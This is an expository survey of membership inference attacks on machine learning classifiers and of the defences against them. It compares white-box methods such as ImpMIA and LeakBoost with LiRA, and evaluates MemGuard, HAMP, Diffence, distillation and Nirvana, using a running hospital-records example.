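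| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 18 | 59.0 | 67.7 | 67.7 | 74.3 |
| Texas hospital records | 29.6 | 64.8 | 63.0 | 63.3 | 68.3 |
| Shopping records | 20 | 60.0 | 67.6 | 67.6 | 73.4 |

The attacks in the last two columns used the same known members, so the difference between them comes from the gradients. But the black-box attack was poor: on AlexNet and the hospital records, it did worse than the baseline attack, which only checks whether the model was right. The gradient attack also did worse than the baseline on AlexNet. For DenseNet, the paper's introduction gives a black-box accuracy of 54.5%, while its results give 67.7%. The lower figure makes the gradients look far more valuable, and it is below the 59% that the baseline attack would reach.

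*Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) repeated the comparison with better black-box attacks. The white-box attack's lead shrank to 0.5 percentage points on the hospital records and 0.6 on CIFAR-100, but was still 5.8 on the shopping records.

The attack lost little accuracy when the attacker didn't know which records were members. Nasr and colleagues also tried an attacker who had a pool of records that partly overlapped the training set but didn't know which ones were in it. This attacker sorted the pool into two clusters and labelled the one with smaller gradients as members. Compared with an attacker who knew which records were members, accuracy fell from 74.3% to 71.2% on DenseNet and hardly changed on AlexNet.

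The figures above are all averages. Carlini and colleagues added gradient length to both LiRA and the simple loss attack, which raised the AUC of each but did not improve either at low false-positive rates (FPRs). In a similar test on CIFAR-10 in *ImpMIA*, an attack based on gradient length had an AUC of 0.61, compared with 0.75 for LiRA. At an FPR of 0.01%, the gradient attack found 0.01% of members, the same as guessing.

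### Features that matter only in the training set

*Stolen Memories* uses a different signal, which is the features a network relies on to make a prediction. In its example, a face-recognition network was trained on a set that included a picture of Tony Blair against a bright pink background. The network recognized him by his face in test pictures, but by the background in the pink one. It gave the right name every time, so a black-box attacker would see nothing odd. An attacker who can see which features the network used has evidence that the pink picture was in the training set.

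The same thing could happen with the hospital's patients. Suppose 10% of the people who do well on a certain drug are smokers, but by chance 30% of those in the training set are. If one of these people smokes, that is weak evidence by itself that their record was in the training set, but an attacker can combine many such features.

Comparing the target with a reference model is difficult because networks don't store features in the same places. One network's twelfth neuron might respond to smoking and another's to age, even if both had the same design and training data. The attack avoids this by reusing the target's lower layers.

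1. The attacker runs other people's records through the target's lower layers to get their features.
2. The attacker trains a new top layer on those features.
3. The attacker subtracts the new layer's weights from the target's. A large difference marks a feature that the target relies on unusually heavily or lightly.
4. For each record, the attacker multiplies the features by these differences and adds up the results. A high total suggests membership.

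For lower layers, the attacker approximates the rest of the network with a linear model around each record, then combines the results from all the layers.

One attack requires the model's weights, the training procedure and some similar data, but no known members. Its best version was right 70.9% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 68.4% for the 2016 shadow-model attack and 66.6% for the baseline. On an MNIST network with a generalization gap of 1.1 points, it was right 57.5% of the time, compared with 50.6% for both black-box attacks. It was also right about 60% of the time against a small model that was trained on artificial data and made no mistakes on members or non-members.

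The shadow-model attack was a weak comparison, since it did no better than the baseline on five of the nine real datasets. LiRA could not be included because it did not yet exist. The confident guesses would also be less reliable if members were rarer. With a strict cut-off, at least 75% of the accusations on MNIST were right, but half the test records were members. If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, that 75% would fall to about 3%. *ImpMIA* could not re-test this attack or Nasr and colleagues' attack because the code for both was unavailable.

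### Lining up the neurons

An attacker can also reorder a reference model's neurons to resemble the target's, and then learn from the reference model's internal activations. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change a network's outputs.

In *Investigating the Effect of Misalignment on Membership Privacy in the White-box Setting* (2023), Cretu, de Montjoye and colleagues found that the mismatch comes mainly from starting the networks with different random weights. Using different training data, or presenting it in a different order, made no noticeable difference. If the hospital starts from a public model, an attacker can start the reference models from the same weights and avoid most of the mismatch.

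Realignment greatly improved attacks based on internal activations, and sometimes improved those based on gradients. When all feature types were combined, it raised the TPR on CIFAR-10 by 4.5% at an FPR of 1%. It takes little computation and requires no known members, so the gain comes from making better use of the weights. However, the comparison was with the same white-box attack without realignment, so it doesn't show that the attack beats LiRA.

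These results seem to conflict with Nasr and colleagues' finding that activations add nothing to the output. Misalignment can't explain that finding, because their attack learned from the target itself. More likely, the two groups measured different things. Cretu and colleagues multiplied each input to the correct answer's neuron by its connection weight, and found new information about membership in these products. The output shows only their total, which can be the same for two patients with very different inputs.

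White-box access is also more common than it sounds. Cretu and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers extracted 245 models from 62,500 Android apps. A hospital that put its classifier in a phone app would be giving the model's weights to anyone who took the app apart.

### Self-influence

Cohen and Giryes's 2024 attack scores each record by estimating how much its presence in the training data would change the model's loss on that same record. The estimate uses the record's gradient and the curvature of the training loss. According to *ImpMIA*, training records that the model classifies correctly tend to have scores very close to zero, while non-members' scores are more spread out. In the original attack, the attacker set the score cut-offs using records whose membership they already knew.

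It did poorly in two re-tests without those cut-offs. In *ImpMIA*, an adapted version had a respectable AUC of 0.87 on CIFAR-100 but found only 0.03% of members at an FPR of 0.01%, while LiRA found 24.26%. In *LeakBoost*, Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues (2026) tested another version on eight combinations of data and network. It found between 0.9% and 1.5% of members at an FPR of 1%. Both groups approximated the curvature crudely to save time, so the original may be somewhat better. But the score is closely related to the size term in Suri and colleagues' analysis, and that term alone did about as well as the simple loss attack.

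### ImpMIA: rebuilding the weights

*ImpMIA* treats the trained weights as a sum of contributions from the training records and tries to work out which records contributed. It builds on a theorem about certain simple networks, trained in very small steps until they classify every training record correctly and then for much longer. The weights of such a network approach a direction that satisfies

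θ = λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + … + λₙgₙ

Here record i's margin is the model's score for the correct answer minus its highest score for a wrong one, and gᵢ is the gradient of that margin. The coefficients λᵢ are never negative and are zero for every record except those with the smallest margin. The attack therefore targets members that the network only just gets right, while a loss attack targets those the network gets right most confidently.

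1. The attacker collects a pool of candidate records that includes at least part of the training set, and discards those the model gets wrong.
2. The attacker computes the margin gradient of each remaining record.
3. The attacker searches for the coefficients that best reproduce the model's weights, working on blocks of about 150,000 weights at a time.
4. The attacker combines each record's coefficients across the blocks. A large, consistent coefficient suggests membership.

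Suppose a model has three weights, (2, 1, 3), and the attacker has three candidates with gradients (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0). The only combination of these gradients that gives the weights is 2 × the first + 1 × the second + 0 × the third, so the first two candidates are probably members. In a real network, the match is only approximate, but there are usually far more weights than candidates, so non-members are unlikely to fit by accident.

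The experiments compared this attack with two black-box attacks, LiRA and RMIA, a later attack that refines LiRA's test. Both black-box attacks used 256 reference models. Their attackers normally knew the training recipe (settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes) and had a pool of examples from the same source as the training data, half of them members. The table shows the share of members (%) each attack found on ResNet-18 at an FPR of 0.01%, with RMIA represented by its better version. CINIC-10 is a larger collection with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10.

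| What the black-box attackers didn't know | Data | LiRA | RMIA | ImpMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | CIFAR-10 | 5.28 | 3.47 | 1.48 |
| Nothing relevant | CIFAR-100 | 24.26 | 25.98 | 9.66 |
| Nothing relevant | CINIC-10 | 7.59 | 0.24 | 3.67 |
| The recipe | CIFAR-10 | 2.56 | 1.89 | 1.48 |
| The recipe | CIFAR-100 | 13.86 | 15.14 | 9.66 |
| The recipe | CINIC-10 | 5.81 | 0.92 | 3.67 |
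| The recipe, the pool's sources or the share of members | CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 2.76 |
| The recipe, the pool's sources or the share of members | CIFAR-100 | 7.90 | 7.35 | 14.86 |
| The recipe, the pool's sources or the share of members | CINIC-10 | 2.27 | 0.15 | 5.32 |

LiRA beat ImpMIA on every dataset, both when LiRA's attacker knew the training recipe and when the recipe was the only information the attacker lacked. RMIA also beat ImpMIA on the two CIFAR datasets in both cases. RMIA's very low scores on CINIC-10 may reflect its sensitivity to training settings, which caused problems throughout these experiments.

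ImpMIA clearly beat the other attacks only in the last setting, where the pool was also very different. The pool held 80,000 pictures: 25,000 members, 5,000 non-members from the same source and 50,000 from elsewhere. The reference models trained on random halves of this mixture, so they were poor imitations of the target. An attacker who noticed that the target did badly on many of the outside pictures might have left some of them out, but the experiments didn't test this. The mixture also changed the task. ImpMIA found nearly twice as many members on CIFAR-10 as it had in the easier-looking setting, and the simple loss attack's AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.76.

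Tuning ImpMIA's hyperparameters also required other networks whose members were known, trained under the same conditions as the targets. The same hyperparameters carried over to two other architectures, where ImpMIA again found more members than LiRA and RMIA in the last setting.

The pool is a bigger obstacle for an outsider. When it contained only 10% of the training set, ImpMIA and LiRA each found about 3% of members on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 0.1%, and LiRA did better when no false positives were allowed. If the hospital trained on 10,000 patients, even a 10% pool would require the files of 1,000 of them. ImpMIA would suit someone who holds a large dataset and wants to know whether a published model was trained on it, but not someone with a single patient's file.

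Part of ImpMIA's appeal is its speed. It took 12 to 16 hours on one processor, compared with about 48 hours for LiRA's 256 reference models when each trained for 400 passes. In the last setting, though, the reference models trained for only 100 passes on a larger set. That should take about 19 hours, so ImpMIA got better results there without saving much time.

### Probing the model with synthetic pictures

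In LeakBoost, the attacker analyses a synthetic picture instead of the candidate picture. The attacker starts with random noise and adjusts it until it produces nearly the same internal activations in the target model as the candidate does. The attacker then computes the model's gradient on this synthetic picture and passes the gradient to GLiR, an existing attack that compares it with gradients typical of members and non-members. Kravchik Taub and colleagues think this process amplifies small differences in how the model represents the two groups.

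The table shows the percentage of members that GLiR found at a false positive rate of 1%, first using the original images and then using the synthetic ones.

| Network | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, synthetic | CIFAR-100, original | CIFAR-100, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-4, a small transformer | 0.91 | 11.80 | 1.37 | 10.60 |
| AlexNet | 1.28 | 20.15 | 1.56 | 30.49 |
| DenseNet | 1.24 | 2.24 | 1.53 | 1.54 |
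| ResNet-18 | 1.18 | 0.95 | 1.62 | 1.86 |

The method worked very well on two networks and made little difference on the other two. Since GLiR uses the weights in both cases, the gain comes from the synthetic pictures and from choosing good settings for them. Kravchik Taub and colleagues chose those settings for each target using 2,000 known members and 2,000 known non-members. An attacker with no known members wouldn't know when to stop adjusting, which could matter a lot because on ViT-4 the signal was strongest after 80 steps and had almost vanished by 200.

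The LeakBoost paper compares its attack only with other white-box attacks, most of which did little better than guessing at this false-positive rate (FPR). It leaves out LiRA and RMIA, so it is unclear whether LeakBoost is the best attack even on AlexNet. On ResNet-18, the evidence suggests that LiRA is stronger. In the *ImpMIA* experiments, LiRA found 5.28% of members on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 0.01%, while LeakBoost found 0.08% at the easier FPR of 0.1%. However, the two attacks had different target models, and LeakBoost's target may have memorized less because its training could stop early.

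### Watching the model change

An attacker can learn more from several versions of a model than from one, which is easiest to see when the model is again just an average. Suppose the hospital publishes the average of some measurement over all its patients so far, updated each month as ten new patients join. After ten months, each patient makes up a hundredth of the published average. But an attacker who has the averages from just before and just after one patient joined can calculate the exact average for the ten patients who joined that month, and she makes up a tenth of it.

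If her value is five standard deviations from the mean, she shifts her month's average by about 1.6 times its random variation, but the final average by only half its random variation. The best attack would be right about 79% of the time with the two averages and 60% with only the final one. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* proves that the other months' averages add nothing when the attacker knows which month to examine. As more months pass, the attacker with only the final average does worse, while the attacker with both averages does just as well as before.

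The paper applies the same idea to ordinary training. The attacker subtracts the change that typical records would have caused from the actual change in the weights between two versions of the model. If what remains points in the direction that would lower the loss on the target record, the record was probably in the new data. The attacker needs both sets of weights, details of the training procedure and some similar data, and does best if also told when the record might have been added. In a test on pictures of clothing, where the attacker saw all ten updates, made without added noise, the attack had an AUC close to 1. Attacks that used only losses did substantially worse.

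Nasr and colleagues got more mixed results from less specialized attacks. When they trained AlexNet on CIFAR-100 in two stages and gave the attacker both versions of the model, the attack correctly distinguished second-stage records from non-members 71.3% of the time, no better than their usual attack on a single model.

In the federated experiments, where four parties trained a model together, the central server examined each party's weights at five points during training. On AlexNet, it was right 85.1% of the time, compared with 75.1% for an attacker with a single finished model. When the server watched only the first 25 passes through the data, it was right 57.4% of the time. On the hospital and shopping records, it did slightly worse than the attacker with a finished model. Each party's training set was smaller than in the single-model tests, so comparing the two attackers doesn't show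 how much observing the training helped by itself.

The server can also interfere with training by altering the shared model to raise the loss on a chosen patient's file, then sending the model back to the hospitals. If one of them has the file, its next round of training will quickly lower the loss again. The server raised its membership inference accuracy on AlexNet to 92.1% by doing this while also cutting one party off from the others' updates. Although this attacker has the weights, most of the improvement comes from interfering with training.

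### Audits of differentially private training

Audits of DP-SGD offer another way to compare levels of access. An auditor trains a model many times, adding a chosen record (a "canary") in about half of the runs, and then tries to tell which runs included it. The inequality t ≤ e^ε × f + δ can be rearranged to give

ε ≥ log[(t − δ)/f]

If the auditor correctly identifies 20% of the runs with the canary and wrongly flags 1% of those without it, ε must be at least about 3. The auditor also has to allow for chance errors in both rates. A higher bound on ε means a more powerful attack. A low bound could mean either that training leaks less than the guarantee allows or that the attack is poor.

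*Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* reports that early audits measured ε values five to ten times smaller than the guarantees. Later auditors got much closer to the guarantees by designing unusual canaries and observing the gradients at every step.

The paper's main audit used a linear classifier for pictures of clothing, trained with ε = 8. Training ran in two, five or ten phases, each on separate data, with a new version released after each phase. The canary was the most unusual of 1,000 real pictures, judged by its gradient, and appeared in only one phase. The paper tested three kinds of auditor.

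- One had the weights from just before and just after the canary's phase.
- One had only the losses on the canary from the same two versions.
- One ran LiRA on the final version's outputs.

The auditor with the weights got the highest value of ε, however many versions were released. With more releases, only its result stayed above zero. It also did better than the auditor with the losses when the guarantee was ε = 1, 2 or 4.

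The comparison between weights and losses is unusually close to fair, because both auditors knew the canary's phase and saw the same two versions. But the auditor with the weights also used reference data and the training settings, while the other only compared two losses and trained no reference models. A better black-box attack might have reduced the difference.

In a second set of audits, the auditor saw the weights after each of ten private updates. The weight-based attack beat the loss-based attacks on the clothing pictures and matched or beat them on CIFAR-10 and the shopping records. Its advantage was clearest when the privacy guarantee was weak.

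None of these auditors worked from the final weights alone, as someone who downloads a published model would. A simplified calculation suggests how much less that person might learn. Suppose training takes 10,000 steps and uses the patient's record in 100 of them. Each use moves the weights by one unit in a known direction, every step adds noise with a standard deviation of one unit in that direction, and the changes add up. An attacker who sees every update and knows which 100 steps used the record can add up just those steps, where the record's total effect is 100 units and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. In the final weights, the record's effect is still 100 units, but the noise from all 10,000 steps has a standard deviation of 100. The best attack on the final weights would be right about 69% of the time, while the attacker who saw every update would almost never be wrong. If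 every step had used the record, the two attackers would do equally well.

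## Which defences still work once the attacker has the weights?

White-box attacks don't yet reliably beat LiRA. But an attacker who has the weights can run the model without any protection its owner has put around it, and then use LiRA on the exact probabilities.

A defence can therefore work against an attacker who has the weights only if it changed those weights. Even then it may not be enough, because many training methods make the model's outputs similar for members and non-members but don't directly constrain its gradients or hidden layers. The guarantee of differential privacy covers everything in the weights, but achieving it lowers accuracy, and most other defences are designed to avoid that loss.

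### Changing the outputs

*MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) leaves the trained classifier unchanged and alters each list of probabilities before the user sees it. Attackers often train their own classifier to tell members from non-members by these outputs, and small, well-chosen changes to the probabilities can fool it.

1. The owner trains an attack classifier on the model's outputs for known members and non-members.
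2. For each query, the owner looks for the smallest change to the probabilities that makes this attack classifier completely unsure, without changing the top category.
3. The owner applies the change with a probability that keeps the expected distortion within a budget. Distortion is the sum of the changes to all the probabilities, ignoring their signs, so it lies between 0 and 2.
4. The owner derives the random choice from the query itself, so that repeating a query always gives the same answer. Otherwise an attacker could repeat it until both versions appeared and work out which was the true one.

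Suppose the hospital's classifier chooses between three treatments and gives a member the probabilities (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) and a non-member (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). If the owner's attack classifier rates (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) as about equally likely to come from a member or a non-member, MemGuard could return that list for both patients. The distortion is 0.54 for the member and 0.20 for the non-member. An attacker who can only query the service sees identical answers, but an attacker with the weights can run the model without MemGuard and see the original top probabilities, 0.97 and 0.60.

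With a budget of 0.27, MemGuard would change the member's probabilities only half the time, so an attacker who can only query the model would sometimes see the 0.97 too.

Jia and colleagues tested MemGuard on Texas hospital records, CH-MNIST's tissue images and records of places people had visited. With a distortion of about 0.8 on the location records and 0.7 on the tissue images, every attack they tried did no better than guessing. But they didn't try the baseline attack, which works just as well against MemGuard because MemGuard doesn't change the predicted labels. The last column gives the baseline attack's accuracy, calculated from the accuracies they report.

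| Data | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Best attack tested, no defence (%) | Baseline attack, with or without MemGuard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 100.0 | 60.3 | 81.1 | 69.8 |
| Texas hospital records | 100.0 | 51.6 | 74.0 | 74.2 |
| CH-MNIST | 99.0 | 72.0 | 63.3 | 63.5 |

On two of the three datasets, the baseline attack against the defended model works slightly better than the best attack tried against the undefended model.

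The attackers in these experiments had only query access. But Jia and colleagues list phone apps among the products that might use such a classifier, and an attacker may extract the bare model from an app.

Chen and Pattabiraman (2024), in *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing*, went further in hiding the probabilities. Their defence, HAMP, has a training step and an output step. In the output step, the owner runs a random, meaningless input through the model and rearranges the resulting probabilities to match the ranking in the real answer, so that only the ranking of the treatments is kept. If the random input gives (0.25, 0.40, 0.35), both patients in the example get (0.40, 0.35, 0.25).

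The output step takes under half a millisecond per query, compared with more than 300 milliseconds for MemGuard. But a doctor using the model can no longer tell a nearly certain prediction from a guess.

Chen and Pattabiraman also tested the two steps separately on the shopping records (PURCHASE-100). The last column shows the share of members that the best of their black-box attacks found at an FPR of 0.1%.

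| Parts of HAMP used | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Members found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 80.9 | 14.37 |
| Output step only | 99.4 | 80.9 | 8.51 |
| Training step only | 91.1 | 81.2 | 1.86 |
| Both | 91.1 | 81.2 | 0.40 |

An attacker who has the weights can remove HAMP's output step, which reduces its protection from the last row to the one above it. The attacker then finds at least 1.86% of members instead of 0.40%, and perhaps more by using gradients. Most of HAMP's protection on this dataset comes from training, so it survives this simple attack. A model defended only by the output step would lose all its protection.

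HAMP's output step mattered more when Aerni and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10. LiRA identified 2.1% of ordinary members with the output step in place and roughly ten times as many without it. On deliberately mislabelled pictures, LiRA without the output step identified more than twice the 28.5% that their label-only attack had found. The results without the output step are a better guide to the protection HAMP gives a hospital that publishes its weights.

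### Changing the inputs

*DIFFENCE* (Peng, Naseh and Houmansadr, 2025) changes the network's input instead of its output. A network is often unusually confident about the exact pictures it trained on, so the defence replaces each picture with a slightly different copy before the network classifies it.

1. The owner adds some random noise to the picture and removes it with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones. The result looks the same but differs in fine detail.
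2. The owner repeats this, usually 30 times, and keeps the copies to which the classifier gives the same label as the original.
3. The owner returns the probabilities for one of these copies. An owner who has some known members and non-members can favour copies whose confidence falls in a range where the two groups look most alike. An owner without them picks a copy at random.

With ResNet-18 on three image datasets, Diffence with the first kind of selection cut the best attack's average accuracy from 77.7% to 65.4%. Random selection cut it to 67.0%, and neither method changed test accuracy. Unlike HAMP's output step, Diffence kept the probabilities about as meaningful as before.

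Peng and colleagues excluded label-only attacks from their main tests and acknowledge that Diffence doesn't directly defend against them. Their CIFAR-100 results show how much this limitation matters. They used the settings from three earlier studies, so the undefended models differ. The baseline figures are again calculated from the training and test accuracies.

| Model | Best attack without Diffence (%) | Best attack with Diffence (%) | Baseline attack (%) |
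|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, HAMP's settings | 67.5 | 66.1 | 66.4 |
| HAMP | 65.9 | 61.5 | 61.5 |
| Undefended, SELENA's settings | 74.5 | 63.0 | 60.8 |
| SELENA | 55.1 | 52.7 | 51.2 |
| Undefended, RelaxLoss's settings | 67.9 | 67.0 | 66.6 |
| RelaxLoss | 57.6 | 57.7 | 58.2 |

Diffence removes nearly all of the attack's lead over the baseline, but it can't do more than that. In two rows the baseline is slightly ahead of the best reported attack, probably because the attacks were scored on a sample of the records. An attacker with the weights can bypass Diffence by feeding the original picture straight to the classifier, and so do at least as well as the first column of figures shows.

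Diffence can also create a second model to protect. By default, Peng and colleagues trained the diffusion model on the same private pictures as the classifier and assumed that attackers couldn't reach it. Someone who copies the hospital's whole server gets both models, and image generators can leak membership too. A diffusion model trained on public ImageNet pictures avoids this problem, but it gave weaker, though still useful, protection against queries.

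### Training that makes outputs look alike

In adversarial regularization, the owner alternates between training an attack network to tell members from non-members by the classifier's outputs and updating the classifier to be accurate and to make that network fail. The method needs some records outside the training set to serve as non-members.

The defence's effect is part of the weights, so nobody can switch it off. But even if it worked perfectly, it would equalize only the attack network's inputs. The length of the last layer's gradient, ‖p − y‖ × ‖h‖, also depends on h, the activations feeding that layer. Suppose a member and a non-member are patients who both get a 60% probability for the right one of two treatments, so ‖p − y‖ is about 0.57 for each. If ‖h‖ is 14 for the member and 10 for the non-member, their gradients have lengths of about 7.9 and 5.7. An attacker who has the weights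 can compute this difference, and training against a simulated black-box attacker does not penalize the classifier for it.

Experiments are needed to find out whether real classifiers show such differences, and most of the evidence on adversarial regularization comes from black-box attacks. In Chen and Pattabiraman's tests on five datasets, it cut the average share of members found at a false positive rate of 0.1% from 13.5% to 1.7%, but it lowered test accuracy by 7.5 points on average and by 15 points on CIFAR-100. On the shopping records, accuracy fell by five points while the generalization gap only narrowed from 18.5 to 18.2 points, so the baseline attack had an advantage of about 0.09 with or without the defence.

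HAMP's training step takes less computation. The owner replaces each label with a much less certain one, such as 60% for the right answer and 40% for the wrong one, and adds a penalty for confident predictions. Chen and Pattabiraman measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probabilities more evenly. On the shopping records, the defence raised average entropy from 0.389 to 4.485 for members and from 0.576 to 4.490 for non-members. With 100 categories, entropy can't exceed 4.605, so the defended model gives almost every category a similar probability.

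The difference in average entropy shrank about thirtyfold, but the leak may not have shrunk. An attacker's success depends on how large the difference is relative to the variation between records, and spreading out all the probabilities shrinks both.

HAMP lowered accuracy by only 0.46 points on average, but it left gaps of 9.5 to 22 points. Chen and Pattabiraman considered only black-box attackers, which they call the more realistic case. RelaxLoss and Li and colleagues' discrepancy penalty have the same limitation, since both control training through losses or output probabilities. MIST also compares outputs, but record by record.

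#### A case where opening the model revealed much more

Aerni and colleagues provide a clear example of hidden layers leaking membership information that the outputs do not reveal. They tested self-supervised learning, which some people expect to protect privacy because most of the network is trained without labels. The owner trains the network to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same picture, then freezes it and trains a simple last layer to predict categories from the features.

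Ordinary LiRA, which looks at the model's confidence in the correct category, misses most of the leak because labels affect only the last layer. Aerni and colleagues instead gave the model pairs of altered copies of a picture and measured how similar the final outputs or hidden features were. Unusually high similarity, compared with reference models, suggests that the network trained on that picture.

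For one version of the method, called MoCo, ordinary LiRA found 2.0% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. The similarity attack found 3.6% using the final outputs and 23.6% using the hidden features. Both similarity attacks used the same kind of reference models, so the sixfold increase comes from access to the hidden features. This comparison is much cleaner than most tests of white-box attacks, which also give the attacker known members or other extra information.

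This result shows that a model can appear fairly private when attacked from outside, even with LiRA, and still leak heavily to an attacker who has the weights. It doesn't show that classifiers trained with HAMP or adversarial regularization leak six times as much through their hidden layers. Self-supervised training works directly on the features, so memory of individual pictures is likely to be strongest there.

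### Releasing a student that never saw the records

An owner can also keep the original model secret and publish a second one trained to imitate it. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed this defence, called distillation for membership privacy (DMP), in *Membership Privacy for Machine Learning Models Through Knowledge Transfer* (2019).

1. The owner trains a "teacher" on the private records in the ordinary way.
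2. The owner runs a separate set of unlabelled reference records through the teacher and notes its probabilities.
3. The owner keeps the reference records on which the teacher is most confident, according to *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021).
4. The owner trains a "student" on those records and the teacher's probabilities, then releases only the student.

This limits what the weights can reveal. If the owner picks the reference records without using the private ones, the student depends on the private records only through the teacher's answers. Someone who has the student's weights therefore can't learn more about the hospital's patients, even from gradients and hidden layers, than someone who saw every reference record with the teacher's answer beside it. Neither HAMP nor adversarial regularization has a comparable limit.

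The teacher's answers may still reveal a good deal. If the teacher has memorized one patient's unusual treatment, it may recommend that treatment for a similar patient in the reference set, and the student will copy it.

#### How accurate is the student?

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report a significantly better balance of privacy and accuracy than earlier defences achieved. Chen and Pattabiraman got much less encouraging results, and also tested SELENA, another distillation defence. The table gives test accuracy, with the gap between the private training records and test records in brackets.

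| Data | Undefended | DMP | SELENA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.7 (12.0) | 85.6 (5.5) | 84.5 (2.3) |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.6 (26.7) | 47.5 (5.9) | 57.6 (4.5) |
| Texas hospital records | 54.8 (22.0) | 43.1 (3.9) | 53.6 (5.0) |
| Locations | 57.4 (42.2) | 54.3 (38.5) | 55.8 (11.6) |

DMP lowered test accuracy by about 12 points on CIFAR-100 and on the hospital records, but by only about one point on CIFAR-10. On the shopping records it lowered accuracy by more than 30 points, so it was left out of that comparison.

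Much of the disagreement is probably about the reference data. *Knowledge Cross-Distillation for Membership Privacy* (2021) describes DMP as needing a public reference set that shares no records with the private one. Chen and Pattabiraman argue that fields such as healthcare often have no such set, so they used artificial records from a generator trained on the private data. Their results give a hospital with no public data reason to be cautious about DMP, but they are weaker evidence about DMP with good public records.

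The artificial records also weaken the limit on what the student can reveal, because private information can reach the student through the generator as well as the teacher. This seems to have happened on the location data, where the generator had only 1,500 records to learn from and, in Chen and Pattabiraman's view, produced records too similar to them. The best attack there found 7.3% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with an average of 0.4% on the other three datasets in the table.

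Even on CIFAR-10, the student correctly classified 91.1% of the private training pictures and 85.6% of the test pictures, although it never trained on the private ones. The baseline attack therefore has an advantage of about 0.03 against the student.

#### What happens to the reference records

The student trains directly on the reference records, so they become its members. A hospital that uses records from 10,000 patients as the private set and from another 10,000 as the reference set may just move the risk from the first group to the second. The teacher's probabilities are softer than ordinary labels, which may reduce how much the student memorizes, but this isn't guaranteed. DMP makes most sense when the reference records are already public or their owners have agreed to the exposure.

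The 2021 survey lists two later methods that distil using only the private records: complementary knowledge distillation and a variant that needs less computation. They don't need public data, but they lose DMP's main advantage for a released model because the student trains on private inputs.

SELENA makes the same trade. The owner trains 25 teachers on overlapping parts of the private data. For each private record, the owner averages the answers of ten teachers that didn't train on it, then trains the student on the record with that average as its label. The teachers' combined answer to a query about a record provably reveals nothing about whether that record was in the training data.

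But as Aerni and colleagues point out, the proof covers only a query about one record in isolation. Suppose a patient has two very similar admissions in the data and someone entered the wrong treatment for one of them. The teachers that label the correct admission may have trained on the one with the error, so the mistake can still reach the student. CIFAR-10 contains a few near-duplicates with conflicting labels.

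Aerni and colleagues imitated such duplicates. On mislabelled pictures without deliberate duplicates, LiRA found 13.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. When they added a correctly labelled copy of each picture to about half of the training sets, it found 52.7%. When they mislabelled the copies too and added them to every training set, it found 99.7%. The last case is artificial, but the second is close to what can happen in real data. All of these attacks used only the student's outputs. The student also trained on the private inputs, so its weights might contain traces that the proof about the teachers' answers doesn't cover.

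Another student was trained entirely on synthetic pictures. The owner builds a generator to match statistics stored in the teacher, then uses the teacher to label the generator's pictures. These pictures don't look like the private ones, which some earlier researchers had taken as a sign of privacy. LiRA found only 1.3% of ordinary members but 72.2% of deliberately mislabelled ones, even though the student never saw those pictures or their wrong labels. The information must have reached the student through the teacher's labels for the synthetic pictures. This is the strongest evidence against assuming that a student is safe because it never trained on the private records.

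### Changing the hidden layers

Wu, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and defending against White-box membership inference attack in deep learning*, designed a defence specifically against attackers who can see inside the model. They compared the distributions of features for training and test records in each hidden layer, and found larger differences there than in the output.

During training, their method, Nirvana, blends the features of several records at a hidden layer where the difference is large. For instance, the next layer might receive 50% of one patient's features, 30% of a second's and 20% of a third's. This resembles mix-up, except that the blending happens inside the network, so the later layers rarely receive one patient's features alone.

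Wu and colleagues tested Nirvana on CIFAR-100, the shopping records and the Texas hospital records. They report that it maintained test accuracy and resisted both black-box and white-box attacks, and that it resisted the white-box attacks better than earlier defences did. Nirvana is therefore one of the few defences with any direct evidence that it would help the hospital that publishes its weights.

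Nirvana's measure compares whole groups of records, so it could be small even if one patient with a rare tumour remained exposed. And blending one layer doesn't directly constrain the gradients of earlier layers, which an attacker with the weights can also compute.

#### Retraining only the layers that differ

In *Decoupling Generalizability and Membership Privacy Risks in Neural Networks*, Fang and Kim (2026) tested whether the parts of a network that help it generalize are the same parts that reveal which examples it was trained on.

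1. Train one network on the whole training set and an identical one on half of it.
2. Run every training record through both networks and measure how far apart their features are at each layer.
3. Compare records that both networks trained on with records that only the first one did. If training on a record leaves no mark on a layer's features, the two groups should show the same spread of distances.

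On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the two groups looked alike through the first three of a ResNet's four stages and differed in the last. ResNets of different depths showed the same pattern. In the transformer-like networks tested, the difference began at the third stage. In VGG networks, it began earlier in the deeper version than in the shallower one.

Fang and Kim then tested how useful each stage's features were by training a separate simple classifier on them. Test accuracy rose quickly through the early stages and levelled off at about the point where the members began to look different. They conclude that once a network runs out of general features to learn, it learns ones that work only on its training set.

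The effect of widening the last stage supports this reading. Increasing its channels from 256 to 2,048 raised test accuracy only from 52.5% to 55.0%, while the difference between the two groups grew steadily.

Their defence freezes the early layers of an ordinarily trained network, resets the later ones and retrains those with an existing defence such as RelaxLoss. For ResNet-18, they retrained the last stage on TinyImageNet and the last two on CIFAR-100. Retraining only the final classification layer didn't work, which agrees with Feldman and Zhang's finding that most of what a network memorizes is in the layers before it.

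RelaxLoss applied to the whole network lowered test accuracy on TinyImageNet from 54.6% to 47.6%, which leaves considerable room for improvement. Fang and Kim report that retraining only the later layers gave higher accuracy with similar or better privacy for both RelaxLoss and adversarial regularization. The improvement for SELENA was very slight. On CIFAR-100, their method didn't significantly improve protection against the baseline attack.

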